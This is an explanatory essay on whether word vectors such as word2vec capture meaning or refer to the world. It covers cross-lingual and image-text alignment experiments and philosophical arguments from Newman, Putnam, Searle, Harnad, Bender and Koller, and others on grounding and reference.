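The toy table of PMI values is small enough to test this. Its invented vectors were (2, -1, 1) for ice, (2, 1, -1) for snow, (-1, -1, 1) for rock and (-1, 1, -1) for powder. If we hide the words and label the vectors A, B, C and D, then A and B are 2.8 apart, as are C and D. A and C are 3 apart, as are B and D. The remaining pairs, A with D and B with C, are 4.1 apart, so the four points form a rectangle with these pairs at opposite corners.

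A solver needs something to compare these distances with. Suppose a laboratory has measured how cold and how loose the four substances are, and the distances between its measurements come out exactly the same. There are 24 ways to label the four points, and four of them fit every distance:

| A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ice | snow | rock | powder |
| snow | ice | powder | rock |
| rock | powder | ice | snow |
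| powder | rock | snow | ice |

A rectangle looks the same after a flip or a half turn, so each of these moves gives another labelling that fits the distances. The distances rule out 20 of the 24 possible labellings, but any of the four points could still be snow.

More words can break the tie. If water has the invented vector (1, 0, 0), it is 1.7 from A and B and 2.4 from C and D. If water is also closer to ice and snow in the laboratory's measurements, only the first two rows remain. Glacier, with the invented vector (2, -1, 2), is 1 from A and 3.6 from B. If the laboratory finds the same for a real glacier, only the first row remains. Only one of the 720 ways to label the six points reproduces all fifteen distances. A real vocabulary has many thousands of words at irregular distances, so its solution might be unique too.

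### What the laboratory supplied

The solver succeeded only because the laboratory provided a second, labelled set of distances. Somebody had to pick out ice and snow, choose coldness and looseness as the properties to measure, and take the measurements. If the laboratory had measured price and colour instead, perhaps no labelling would have fitted. Without the second set, the solver would know only how six points are arranged, and six towns could be arranged the same way.

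The mathematician Max Newman made the general point in 1928, in an article on Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. Russell had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know almost nothing about the physical world except its structure, meaning the pattern of relations among its parts. Newman replied that this would be hardly any knowledge at all:

1. Take a pattern, such as the fifteen distances among the six points.
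2. Take any six objects, say a spoon, a bus ticket and four pebbles, and pair each one with a point.
3. Define a relation between the objects by copying the pattern. The spoon is "2.8 from" the bus ticket because their points are 2.8 apart. In logic, any such list counts as a relation.
4. The six objects now have the structure. To say that some relation among things has this structure is therefore to say only that there are enough things.

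Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman, and the same point applies directly to word vectors. The claim that they share a structure with the world has content only once somebody specifies which relations between things count, such as differences in temperature. The distances between the vectors don't include that information.

One might hope that whole sentences would settle what distances can't. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even knowing which sentences are true would not be enough. His argument works by swapping things around, and it can be run on snow and rock:

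1. Make snow and rock each other's partners, and let everything else be its own partner.
2. Let the word "snow" refer to rock and the word "rock" refer to snow.
3. Change the other words to compensate. "Cold" now applies to a thing if its partner is cold.
4. "Snow is cold" now means that rock's partner is cold. Rock's partner is snow, so the sentence is true, as it was before.

The same adjustment works for relations such as "colder than", so every sentence keeps its truth value even though "snow" now refers to rock. Putnam, for example, reinterprets "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees.

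Nobody seems to mean anything so contrived by "cold", but whatever rules out that meaning lies outside the pattern of relations among words. It might be that some properties are more natural than others, or that speakers have touched snow.

### Translating without a dictionary

Experimenters get around Newman's objection by fixing the second set of distances in advance. The simplest choice is the word vectors of another language.

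Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the vectors for one to five in English had much the same arrangement as those for uno to cinco in Spanish. They attributed this to all common languages sharing concepts grounded in the real world, such as that a cat is an animal smaller than a dog. Using the 5,000 most frequent English words and their Spanish translations, they calculated the linear map that best carried the English vectors onto the Spanish ones, then applied it to the next 1,000 words. The right translation was the nearest Spanish vector for 53% of these words and among the nearest five for 75%. The paper's headline figure of almost 90% covers only the half of the words to which the method gave the highest confidence scores.

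The 5,000 known pairs are a large hint. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, removed it. They trained vectors for each language separately on its own Wikipedia, and restricted the map to (nearly) a rotation, which leaves all distances within a language unchanged. Their method then had three steps:

1. Train a second program, the discriminator, to tell rotated English vectors from Spanish ones, while adjusting the rotation so that the discriminator fails. This lays one cloud of points over the other without any word pairs.
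2. Among frequent words, collect the pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours. Treat these as a provisional dictionary and calculate the best rotation for it.
3. Translate each word by its nearest neighbour, with a correction for "hubs", words whose vectors are close to a great many others.

They tested 1,500 words in each language, with 200,000 candidate answers, so a random guess would almost never be right. The table compares the results with those from the same kind of rotation calculated using a 5,000-word dictionary.

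| English to | no known pairs | 5,000 known words |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| **German** | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| **Russian** | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| **Chinese** | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| **Esperanto** | 28.2% | 29.3% |

For Spanish and German, the dictionary did not improve the results. This solves the labelling puzzle on a large scale and shows that the arrangement of a vocabulary can be distinctive enough to match two sets of words without any known translations.

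Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, found that the success depended on favourable conditions. They ran the same method on other languages, and compared it with a rotation calculated from words that happen to be spelled identically in both languages:

| English to | no known pairs | identically spelled words |
|---|---|---|
| **Spanish** | 81.89% | 82.62% |
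| **Polish** | 46.83% | 52.63% |
| **Turkish** | 32.71% | 39.22% |
| **Greek** | 0.07% | 42.96% |
| **Finnish** | 0.09% | 28.01% |
| **Estonian** | 0.00% | 31.45% |

The right-hand column shows that a usable rotation existed for Greek, Finnish and Estonian, but the blind search usually missed it. It found one in about one run in ten, and then did as well as it had on Turkish. A few reliable word pairs were therefore more useful than the shape of the whole vocabulary. Using a Finnish collection of 1.7 billion words, over a hundred times larger than the original, did not help.

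Two other experiments in the paper matter more for the link between vectors and the world, because they show that the arrangement of a vocabulary depends on the algorithm and the choice of texts as well as on what the words name. When the English vectors came from one kind of text, such as parliamentary debates, and the Spanish ones from another, such as medical documents, accuracy fell close to zero. It also fell from 81.89% to 0.00% when Søgaard and colleagues computed the Spanish vectors with a variant of skip-gram that predicts a word from its neighbours instead of the neighbours from the word. The Spanish text was the same, and the new vectors were about as good as the old ones at predicting which Spanish words people consider similar.

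### Matching one text model to another

Language models that turn each passage into a single vector also produce spaces that look unrelated. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried to translate between such spaces without vectors for the same passage from both models. They took a million passages for one model and a million different ones for the other, and trained a network, vec2vec, to make the translated vectors indistinguishable from real ones. They also trained it to preserve the distances between vectors and to allow accurate translation back.

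When vec2vec translated a passage's vector from one model to another, the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right passage 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 0.01% for a random guess. Models built on the same base network were easy pairs because their vectors were so similar that no translation was necessary. For models with different base networks, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, but vec2vec still reached at least 82%. Its accuracy for these pairs fell to between 1% and 60% on medical records, which were unlike anything in its training data. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images and their captions.

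Jha and colleagues reported the best of several vec2vec training runs for each pair of models. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026), Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues reran vec2vec and averaged over all runs, because someone without the right answers can't tell which run is best. They measured the share of candidates that lie closer than the true match, which is 0 for a perfect translation and 0.5 for a random one. Vec2vec scored 0.41. Their own method, which only looks for the best rotation, scored 0.0000 on the same ten pairs. The spaces therefore have nearly the same arrangement, but vec2vec's training doesn't find it reliably.

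But all these matches are between text and text. A solver who has paired snow with the Spanish word nieve, or one model's vector for a weather report with another model's, still can't tell which substance either one is about.

### Matching words to colours

Colour offers a second set of distances that doesn't come from text. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* compares the vectors of 18 English colour words with CIELAB, a colour space whose distances reflect how different two colours look to people. The researchers ranked the pairs of words by the similarity of their vectors and by the similarity of their colours, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

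| vectors | rank correlation |
|---|---|
| **PMI, three window sizes** | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| **fastText, a static relative of word2vec** | 0.23 |
| **BERT, best layer** | 0.26 |
| **RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, best layer** | 0.33 |

The agreement is weak but above chance for most of these vectors, and some of it is already in the co-occurrence counts. It comes mostly from broad groups, such as violet with purple and pink, and not from the order within a group. The researchers knew from the start which vector stood for which colour. With agreement this weak, matching vectors to colours without that knowledge would probably mix up neighbouring colours.

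*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) compared colour similarity judgements from people with typical colour vision with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without using the colour labels, the researchers searched for the pairing of colours that best preserved the similarities. The people's judgements could be aligned with those of the recent GPT models but not with mathematical colour spaces, even though they correlated fairly well with the similarities in those spaces. A high correlation between two sets of distances therefore doesn't guarantee that a solver could recover the labels from them.

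### Matching words to pictures

Photographs provide distances between many more things. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023) represented each concept in two ways: by averaging its image vectors from a model trained on pictures, and by averaging a language model's vectors for its name in Wikipedia sentences. They used 70% of the concepts to calculate a rotation aligning the two sets of vectors, then tested it on the rest. A correct name was among the nearest 100 of 79,059 words for up to about 64% of the concepts, compared with 0.15% by chance and 0.6% for a control that used only word length and frequency. Larger language models did better than smaller ones of the same family. But Li and colleagues, like Mikolov, Le and Sutskever, started with known pairs.

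Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched classes of images to their names without giving the solver any known pairs of images and text. They averaged the image vectors for each of ten classes, such as cat, dog and airplane, did the same for text describing each class, and searched for the pairing that best preserved the distances between classes. There are 3,628,800 ways to pair ten classes with ten names. With DINOv2, an image model trained without any text, the pairing they found was right for 80% of the classes in one collection and 100% in another. A random pairing would get 10% right on average.

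The solver had some help, because people had already sorted the photographs into classes. When a program grouped unsorted photographs by similarity instead, at best 51% of them got the right name. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues used the correct answers to pick out classes on which images and text already agreed, so those results don't show that a solver could match an arbitrary vocabulary. They also name two obstacles in principle. One is symmetry, as with the rectangle of ice, snow, rock and powder. The other is that some terms, such as "freedom of speech", have no picture.

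*RankAlign* (Zhao, Fiorucci and Ballan, 2026) replaced each similarity score with its rank, because a cat may be more like a dog than like a lorry in both images and text, but by different amounts. In matching all 100 classes of a standard collection, it reached 79% accuracy, compared with 15% for the 2025 method and 1% by chance. However, the image vectors came from CLIP, which had learned from captions, so language had already helped to shape the distances between them.

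Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues did without the classes. They took a set of photographs and a set of captions for different photographs, and looked for the rotation that best aligned their embeddings. Across 21 pairs of image and text models, an average of 15.4% of captions ranked closer to a photograph than its own caption did. Chance would give 50%, and a version of CLIP trained on 400 million image-text pairs got 0.06%. The alignment put 47.4% of pictures in the correct class out of ten. It captured the kind of scene and the broad category of object, but often missed the details.

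Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, found that matching one image model to one text model failed in 68 of 105 attempts, where failure meant that more than 5% of captions ranked ahead of the right one. When they first combined seven sets of image vectors into one space and three sets of text vectors into another, all 105 attempts succeeded, and the average share of captions ranked ahead of the right one fell from 14.6% to 1%. This suggests that quirks of individual models had obscured much of the arrangement that images and text share. Naming pictures remained hard, though average accuracy on ten classification tests rose from 10.9% to 19.6%.

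In the last two experiments the text was captions, which people write while looking at a picture. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the agreement between language and image models keeps growing in newer models only if the captions are clean and informative. This agreement also stays well below the agreement between two models of the same kind. Ordinary writing leaves out much of what everyone can see, so it should be harder to match to images.

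### The world, or one more representation?

Li and colleagues argue that image models and language models learn from independent data, so only the world they both describe could make them similar. Researchers often frame this idea as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, models trained on different kinds of data converge on the same arrangement as they get larger, because the same reality lies behind all the data.

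The two kinds of data reflect the same world, but people also produced both. People chose what to photograph and what to write about, and sorted many of the photographs into named categories. In Li and colleagues' results, the models that had learned to classify photographs into such categories matched language best, and those that had learned only to fill in missing parts of pictures came last. The models also differ in design, so this doesn't prove that the categories made the difference. Human choices can't explain everything either, because DINOv2 learned without captions or category names, and its distances were still enough to match most of the ten classes to their names. The most likely reason is that cats look more like dogs than like airplanes.

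Part of the apparent agreement comes from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some similarity scores rise with the size of the models even when the models have no more in common. After correction for this, the overall similarity between image and language models was considerably weaker, but their agreement about which items are near neighbours remained. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that if similarity of structure is the only test of what a model represents, accidental similarity counts as representation too. This is close to Newman's objection, except that in these experiments the accidental similarity can be estimated and subtracted.

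The blind matches are therefore good evidence that text vectors contain information about visible things. Patterns that came from writing habits unrelated to cats and airplanes would not match patterns in photographs of them. The matches are weaker evidence that the vectors refer to those things, because an image vector is also a list of numbers computed by a program. Matching it to the vector for "snow" connects two lists, and somebody still has to know that the photographs show snow and not, say, salt.

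This knowledge can't come from the match itself. Yin and colleagues point out that the score the search is designed to maximise can be high even when the matches are wrong, just as all four labellings of the rectangle fit perfectly. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues can predict quite well which models will match, but only from examples whose correct pairing they already know. In all these experiments, people who knew what was in the pictures checked the answers.

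Photographs have one advantage over text, which is that light from the snow reached the camera, whatever anyone called the snow and however the image vectors were later arranged. If that causal link makes an image vector about snow, a word vector matched to it might also become connected to snow. But that connection would depend on what was in front of the camera, which can't be determined from distances between vectors alone.

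## Do relations between words amount to understanding?

A 2022 survey asked researchers in language processing whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half agreed. Both groups had seen much the same models, so they probably disagreed about what understanding is as well as about what the models do. Most arguments on either side concern language models, but word2vec is a good test case for these arguments because its procedure is simple and nobody disputes how it works.

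### A room with a table of numbers

The best-known argument against understanding in machines is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him Chinese writing, and he looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes other shapes back. The rules are so good that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the man understands nothing. The argument runs as follows:

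1. A computer program handles symbols only by their form, as the man does.
2. Understanding a language involves knowing what its symbols mean.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So a computer can't understand a language just by running a program.

The man in the Chinese room could solve analogies the way word2vec does. He would have cards for the Chinese characters for ice, snow, rock and powder, each with its invented vector from the toy PMI table. When someone passed in the first three characters, he would calculate snow - ice + rock, find the card with the matching vector and pass out the character for powder. He would solve the analogy without knowing that it was about substances. Real vectors would require more cards and more arithmetic, but the same kinds of steps.

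Searle's critics usually reply that the man is only part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. Both sides rely on intuitions about a rulebook for holding a conversation, which would be so vast that those intuitions may be unreliable. This doubt doesn't help the case that word2vec understands, because the whole system is a table of word vectors and some simple arithmetic.

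The argument depends mostly on its third premise. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, treats this premise as an empirical claim that could be false. He argues that language models are too small to memorise their training text, so they can only predict missing words by guessing, and that good guessing requires semantics. Word2vec also compresses its training text, and its vectors hold patterns such as the contrast between frozen and not frozen. But Searle could accept all of this and still deny that such a pattern is a meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière leave the Chinese room aside, partly because Searle never explained what he meant by understanding.

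### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated what he called the symbol grounding problem by asking whether anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone. Suppose an English dictionary defines snow as "frozen water that falls in flakes", frozen as "turned to ice", and ice as "frozen water". A reader who knows no English could follow these definitions forever without learning that "snow" refers to the cold white stuff outside.

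The problem is hardest for someone with no first language. A person who already speaks one might decipher the dictionary, much as Conneau and colleagues matched English and Spanish vectors without known translations. But that works only because the person already understands one of the languages. Word2vec has no earlier language to build on.

Harnad was criticizing older AI, whose symbols were arbitrary labels. Word vectors aren't arbitrary, because the vectors for snow and sleet lie close together as a result of people using the two words in similar ways. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this makes no difference to the problem, since a vector still leads only to other vectors, in what they call "a carousel of numbers".

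Harnad's solution was to connect symbols to the senses. Neural networks would learn what snow looks like and which features all snow shares, and the word would attach to those. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that this only connects one internal state to another. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such recordings. The network would associate the word snow with a white field, a crunching sound and shovelling, but it would still be predicting recordings from other recordings, as a language model predicts text from text. Although the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, Coelho Mollo and Millière regard that as a difference of degree.

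### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) raised the same worry about language models with their octopus test. Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it. In their thought experiment, an octopus intercepts messages between two islanders but can't observe their intentions or the things they write about. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn what the messages mean, and predict that it would fail if an islander asked for advice on building a coconut catapult.

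Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so they change the story and suppose that the islanders might never notice the switch. Many people will still feel that the octopus's messages mean nothing. But if the octopus always answers as a person would, the story no longer predicts a failure, such as on questions about catapults, that an experiment could detect.

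They also think that Bender and Koller separate form and meaning too sharply. The order of words often follows the order of events, as in "Veni, vidi, vici", and words co-occur partly because the things they name do. An octopus could therefore learn a good deal about coconuts from the cable, just as word vectors hold some information about animals and cities, but this would not settle whether its signals were about coconuts.

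Word2vec learns much less from language than the octopus does. It doesn't answer messages, and its ideal vectors depend only on how often pairs of words co-occur. Anyone who accepts the octopus argument that language models lack meaning should be at least as sure that word2vec lacks it.

### What can be proved

A thought experiment relies on the reader's judgement, so some researchers have looked for proofs. Bender and Koller had argued that a system could not learn to run computer programs by reading code alone. Critics replied that code often contains assertions, which provide clues. For example, a programmer may set x to 3 and then assert that x equals 3, and such assertions are usually true.

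In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked how much meaning a learner could acquire from perfect clues of this kind. Their learner may ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. After a finite number of questions, it must give each expression a representation. It succeeds if a second program, which can't ask questions, can always tell from the representations and the context whether two expressions have the same value.

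They proved that this is possible if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in plain arithmetic, where 2 + 6 is always 8. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and represents each expression by the position of the first string with the same value. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when their values are equal.

They also proved that it can be impossible if values depend on context. Their example is a family of programming languages, each with its own secret number M, which may be infinite:

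1. Each program contains a number n and a function that returns True if n is less than M.
2. The learner has to find out when the function's value is the same as True.
3. Suppose it tests the function for values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "the same".
4. That is what would happen if M were infinite, but also if M were 1,001.
5. The two languages differ as soon as n reaches 1,001, so the learner's representations must be wrong for one of them.

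A larger test only moves the problem to a larger number, so no finite number of questions is enough.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The learner must be right for every n, however large. If it knew that M was at most a million, it could find M with about 20 questions by halving the range each time. The result also assumes that the values depend only on the surrounding text, never on the state of the world. Merrill and colleagues say that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they think a similar result is likely. Lack of contact with the world is probably not why the learner fails. A person with hands and eyes who could ask only the same questions would fail too, because they would still not know M.

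*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested the idea on language models. Models trained only on expressions from a simple logical language learned to compare and evaluate them when each expression had a fixed value. Models did substantially worse with a version of the language in which values depended on context.

Natural language is full of such words, including powder. But word2vec has a more basic problem, because it is trained only on pairs of neighbouring words, not on whole assertions.

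Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, proved another kind of limit, on how often anyone can recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. If there are N possible meanings, the probability p of choosing the right one satisfies

p ≤ 1 - [ H - H₂(p) ] / log₂(N - 1)

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the meaning given the words, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability p. Suppose someone texts "We need more powder", and that on the words alone fresh snow, gunpowder, baking powder and face powder are equally likely. Then N is 4, H is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the highest p that satisfies the formula is 0.25, which no amount of training can raise. If the message comes from a ski lodge, the uncertainty disappears, so the context provides 2 bits of information.

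Cheng and Cotterell tested the limit on about 905,000 short lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out the pronoun. The task was to identify the pronoun the speaker had in mind. The theoretical ceiling was about 93%. A simple rule, to use the pronoun if there is one and otherwise choose "I", reached 85%. Six models did little better, although three of them had also learned from images.

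Cheng and Cotterell conclude that systems trained on text without its context learn "provably impoverished" representations of what speakers intend. The theorem supports this for a line read in isolation, but it also applies to a Chinese speaker who reads the same line without that context. Language models usually receive much longer passages, which supply some of the missing context. A static vector stands for a word outside any sentence, so it receives none.

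### Meaning as a role among words

The opposite view is that relations between words are most of what meaning is. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended it in 2022, drawing on a theory that philosophers call conceptual role semantics:

1. The meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts.
2. People use words such as justice, prime number and quark perfectly well, though they can't see or touch what these words stand for.
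3. A program can learn relations between concepts from text.
4. So a program can learn much of what words mean from text.

The relations for snow would include that it is cold, falls from the sky and turns into water when it warms up. A person who knows these things can infer, for example, that a puddle on the floor may have come from snow on somebody's boots.

Static vectors capture only a small part of such a role. Søgaard gives the example that buying a car implies buying a vehicle, but not the reverse. The cosine similarity between car and vehicle is the same in both directions, so it can't represent this difference. It also can't reliably distinguish similar meanings from opposite ones, since words like cold and hot have similar vectors. If meaning is a role in reasoning, the case for attributing it to language models is much stronger than the case for attributing it to word2vec.

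The main objection is that a word's role among other words doesn't determine what it refers to. Putnam argues that one could swap what "snow" and "rock" refer to and adjust the other words without changing whether any sentence is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly object that indefinitely many networks of ideas are coherent, and that something outside a network has to make it fit our world. They make an exception for words such as "and" and "or", whose meaning does seem to consist entirely of their role.

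Piantadosi and Hill can reply that meaning doesn't require reference, since many meaningful words refer to nothing identifiable. This is convincing for justice but much less so for snow. The quark example is also weaker than it looks. Nobody has touched a quark, but physicists explain quarks with words such as collision and track, which connect to things they have handled and seen. The example shows that a word can do without a direct link to experience, but it doesn't show that a whole network of words can. Blind adults who know what animals look like don't show this either, since they have other senses.

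### Borrowed reference

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a word can refer to something its user has never had contact with. They compare two cases, borrowing partly from Putnam. In one, ants crawling across the sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In the other, Luke, who has just started a logic class, texts the same sentence. Luke's message is false, because Kurt Gödel proved the theorem, but it is still about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, while the ants' pattern isn't about anyone.

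Luke's only information about Peano is false, so his beliefs can't be what connects the name to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that the connection is historical. Luke got the name from people who got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. The argument for language models then has three steps:

1. A word refers to whatever its history in a community of speakers connects it with, whether or not the speaker has any experience of the thing.
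2. The words in a language model's training text have such histories.
3. So if the model belongs to the community, its words refer.

Firn is old snow that is turning into ice. A woman who has always lived in the tropics reads that some climbers crossed the firn. She can now ask what firn is, and her question is about firn, even though she couldn't tell it from ice if she saw it.

Putnam also imagined a planet just like Earth, except that its lakes contain a different substance that looks and behaves like water. People there call it "water" too, but their word refers to that substance, not ours. Suppose the planet's snow is made of this substance and its inhabitants have written exactly the same texts as we have. Word2vec, starting from the same random numbers, would compute the same vector for "snow" on both planets. On Putnam's theory, the word refers to different things on the two planets,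 so no one could tell from the vector alone what it refers to.

For Mandelkern and Linzen, the central question is whether a language model belongs to a linguistic community, and they don't claim to have settled it. They think chatbots look more like Luke than like the ants because chatbots speak and interact in ordinary ways. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that, according to Kripke, borrowing a word also requires an intention to use it as others do. Luke wants his "Peano" to refer to the person his teacher talks about. Whether a language model has any such intention is disputed.

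The case for word2vec is much weaker on both counts. It doesn't converse with anyone, and it completes an analogy by returning a word from a list. If that word is "snow", it may well refer to snow, because the people who wrote the training text used it that way. But the word in a geography book's index refers to snow for the same reason, and an index doesn't belong to a community of speakers.

Philosophers still disagree about how much reference can pass through text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models inherit the structure that human experience has given to text, but cannot themselves ground words. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) accepts much the same inheritance but concludes that models can have a derivative kind of reference. It argues that people's use of words to refer to things leaves traces in the relations between words, and that training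 can turn these traces into stable relations between numbers, which can carry this reference. Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy defend the opposing view, which looks for meaning inside the system, in a reply to Mandelkern and Linzen published in *Computational Linguistics* in June 2026. Søgaard, discussing an earlier draft, says they accept the historical account for some parts of speech but not as a general theory.

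### Being wrong about snow

Coelho Mollo and Millière take a middle course, on which some language models refer and others don't. Their case rests on the five kinds of grounding that they distinguish:

| kind of grounding | what it connects | example for snow |
|---|---|---|
| **referential** | a word and the thing it names | the word and the snow outside |
| **sensorimotor** | a word and perceptions or movements | the word and the feeling of cold hands |
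| **relational** | a word and other words | the word and cold, flake, melt |
| **communicative** | the people in a conversation | checking whether "powder" means fresh snow |
| **epistemic** | a word and a store of information | the word and a database of melting points |

Word2vec clearly has relational grounding, but no sensorimotor or communicative grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding solves the grounding problem, because the other kinds connect representations to other representations or to other people's words, which themselves need grounding.

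On their account, referential grounding requires two things. The internal state must carry information about the thing because of some causal link, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have acquired the function of representing that thing, through learning or selection. This function makes mistakes possible. Smoke can't misrepresent fire, because it doesn't have the function of representing it, but a brain cell that evolved to detect edges makes a mistake if it fires when there is no edge.

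Text supplies the causal link indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it, and a language model learns from such testimony too. The word2vec vector for snow meets this part of the test because people who had seen snow wrote the training text.

The function is harder to acquire. A model trained to predict the next word succeeds when its prediction matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that further training with human feedback changes this. People rank the model's answers partly by whether they are true, and training rewards the kind of answers that rank highly. They think this gives the model the function of producing true statements, so an output such as "snow is hot" counts as a failure. They suggest more tentatively that worked examples in a prompt, or training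 on records of games, can provide a similar standard within a narrow area.

Word2vec gets nothing of this kind. If writers constantly called snow hot, a vector that reflected this usage would be a complete success, so nothing word2vec does can count as a mistake about snow. Coelho Mollo and Millière reach a similar conclusion about CLIP, because matching captions to pictures doesn't give it the right function either. So on their theory, a chatbot trained on text and feedback can refer to snow, even though a program that has processed photographs of snow can't.

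Word2vec's makers can choose its settings according to how well the vectors answer analogy questions, and the answers to questions about capitals are facts about the world. This is a kind of selection, and Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that design choices may amount to selection, so it could be used to argue that the vectors represent things in the world. But it acts on a few settings that affect every vector at once, so it hardly gives the vector for snow the function of representing snow.

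Søgaard raises a different objection, imagining a language model already so good that training with feedback leaves all its numbers unchanged. The models before and after training are identical, but only the second has had the training that supposedly gives it reference. If copies of both spread across the internet, some would refer and others wouldn't, although nobody could tell them apart. Søgaard finds this absurd. A defender of the historical view could answer that a perfect forgery of a banknote also differs from a real one only in its history. This is a reasonable answer about reference, but it is harder to accept about understanding, which most people would expect to show in what a system can do.

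### What people do with the word

Lake and Murphy (2020), in *Word meaning in minds and machines*, start from what people can do. They list five abilities that any theory of how people represent word meanings has to explain. The right-hand column applies the list to a static vector:

| ability | Lake and Murphy's example | static vector |
|---|---|---|
| **describing what one sees** | "That knife is in the wrong place." | no link to anything visible |
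| **choosing words to express a wish or plan** | "I am looking for a knife to cut the butter." | no wishes or plans |
| **following an instruction** | "Pick up the knife carefully." | no actions, and word order is lost |
| **understanding new combinations** | "That's a real apartment dog." | partly |
| **learning from what people say** | "Sharks are fish but dolphins are mammals." | slowly, and sometimes the wrong thing |

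It would be unfair to conclude that word2vec lacks understanding just because it can't see or handle objects. Lake and Murphy accept this, and ask whether a representation would support these abilities if somebody attached a camera or a robot. A static vector for snow would place it near sleet, but wouldn't identify which patterns of light and colour in a camera image are snow. Researchers have aligned word vectors with image vectors to some extent, but an image model then does the visual processing.

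Lake and Murphy doubt that matching words with pictures is enough for understanding. They took an image recogniser that identified ordinary umbrellas perfectly and tested it on photographs of frogs, monkeys and other animals sheltering under leaves or flowers. The median rank of "umbrella" was 181st among its 1,000 possible labels. People see the resemblance because they know what an umbrella is for.

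The simplest way to represent an instruction with static vectors is to add up the vectors of its words. "Clear the snow and leave the ice" then has the same vector as "Clear the ice and leave the snow", so a robot that relied on this sum could not determine which to shovel.

Addition does better on short combinations, such as a country's name plus "capital". But snow tyres are for driving on snow, while a snow cannon makes it, and adding the same "snow" vector can't easily produce both relations. Some combinations also have properties that neither word suggests on its own. In a 1988 study by Murphy, people judged that empty stores typically lose money, though neither stores nor empty things typically do.

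A child who hears "dolphins are not fish" learns that dolphins and fish are different kinds of animal. Word2vec's vectors barely move, because the sentence adds only a handful of pairs to the billions that word2vec has already processed. They may also move the wrong way. Dolphins and fish form a real pair in the sentence, so training moves the vector for dolphins towards the neighbour vector for fish.

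Lake and Murphy credit word vectors with capturing similarity. They looked up the nearest neighbours of dog in vectors from a relative of skip-gram trained on 630 billion words, and found puppy, canine, beagle and cat. An older method gave barked, wagging and leash, which are associated with dogs rather than similar to them. But knowing what a word is similar to isn't enough to use it, because someone could know exactly how similar sheep and goats are and still be unable to tell which is which in a field.

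The list describes human word meaning, so one could object that a machine might understand words differently. It also no longer separates people from machines as clearly as it did in 2020, because current language models follow written instructions and interpret new word combinations far better than the systems Lake and Murphy tested. Word2vec still does badly on the list, and more training text wouldn't help, because the missing abilities depend on things its vectors don't record.

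### Disagreements about facts and about words

Søgaard sorts the debate about language models into five positions and adds his own. The last column extends each position to word2vec:

| position | defenders | what it implies for word2vec |
|---|---|---|
| **form only, no meaning** | Searle, Bender and Koller | no meaning |
| **relations between words, no reference** | Piantadosi and Hill, Baggio and Murphy | some meaning |
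| **reference through matching structure** | Pavlick, Søgaard's earlier work | some reference, where the vectors match the world |
| **reference through a chain of speakers** | Mandelkern and Linzen | reference only if it belongs to the community |
| **reference only after human feedback** | Butlin, Coelho Mollo and Millière | no reference |
| **reference through both structure and history** | Søgaard | some reference |

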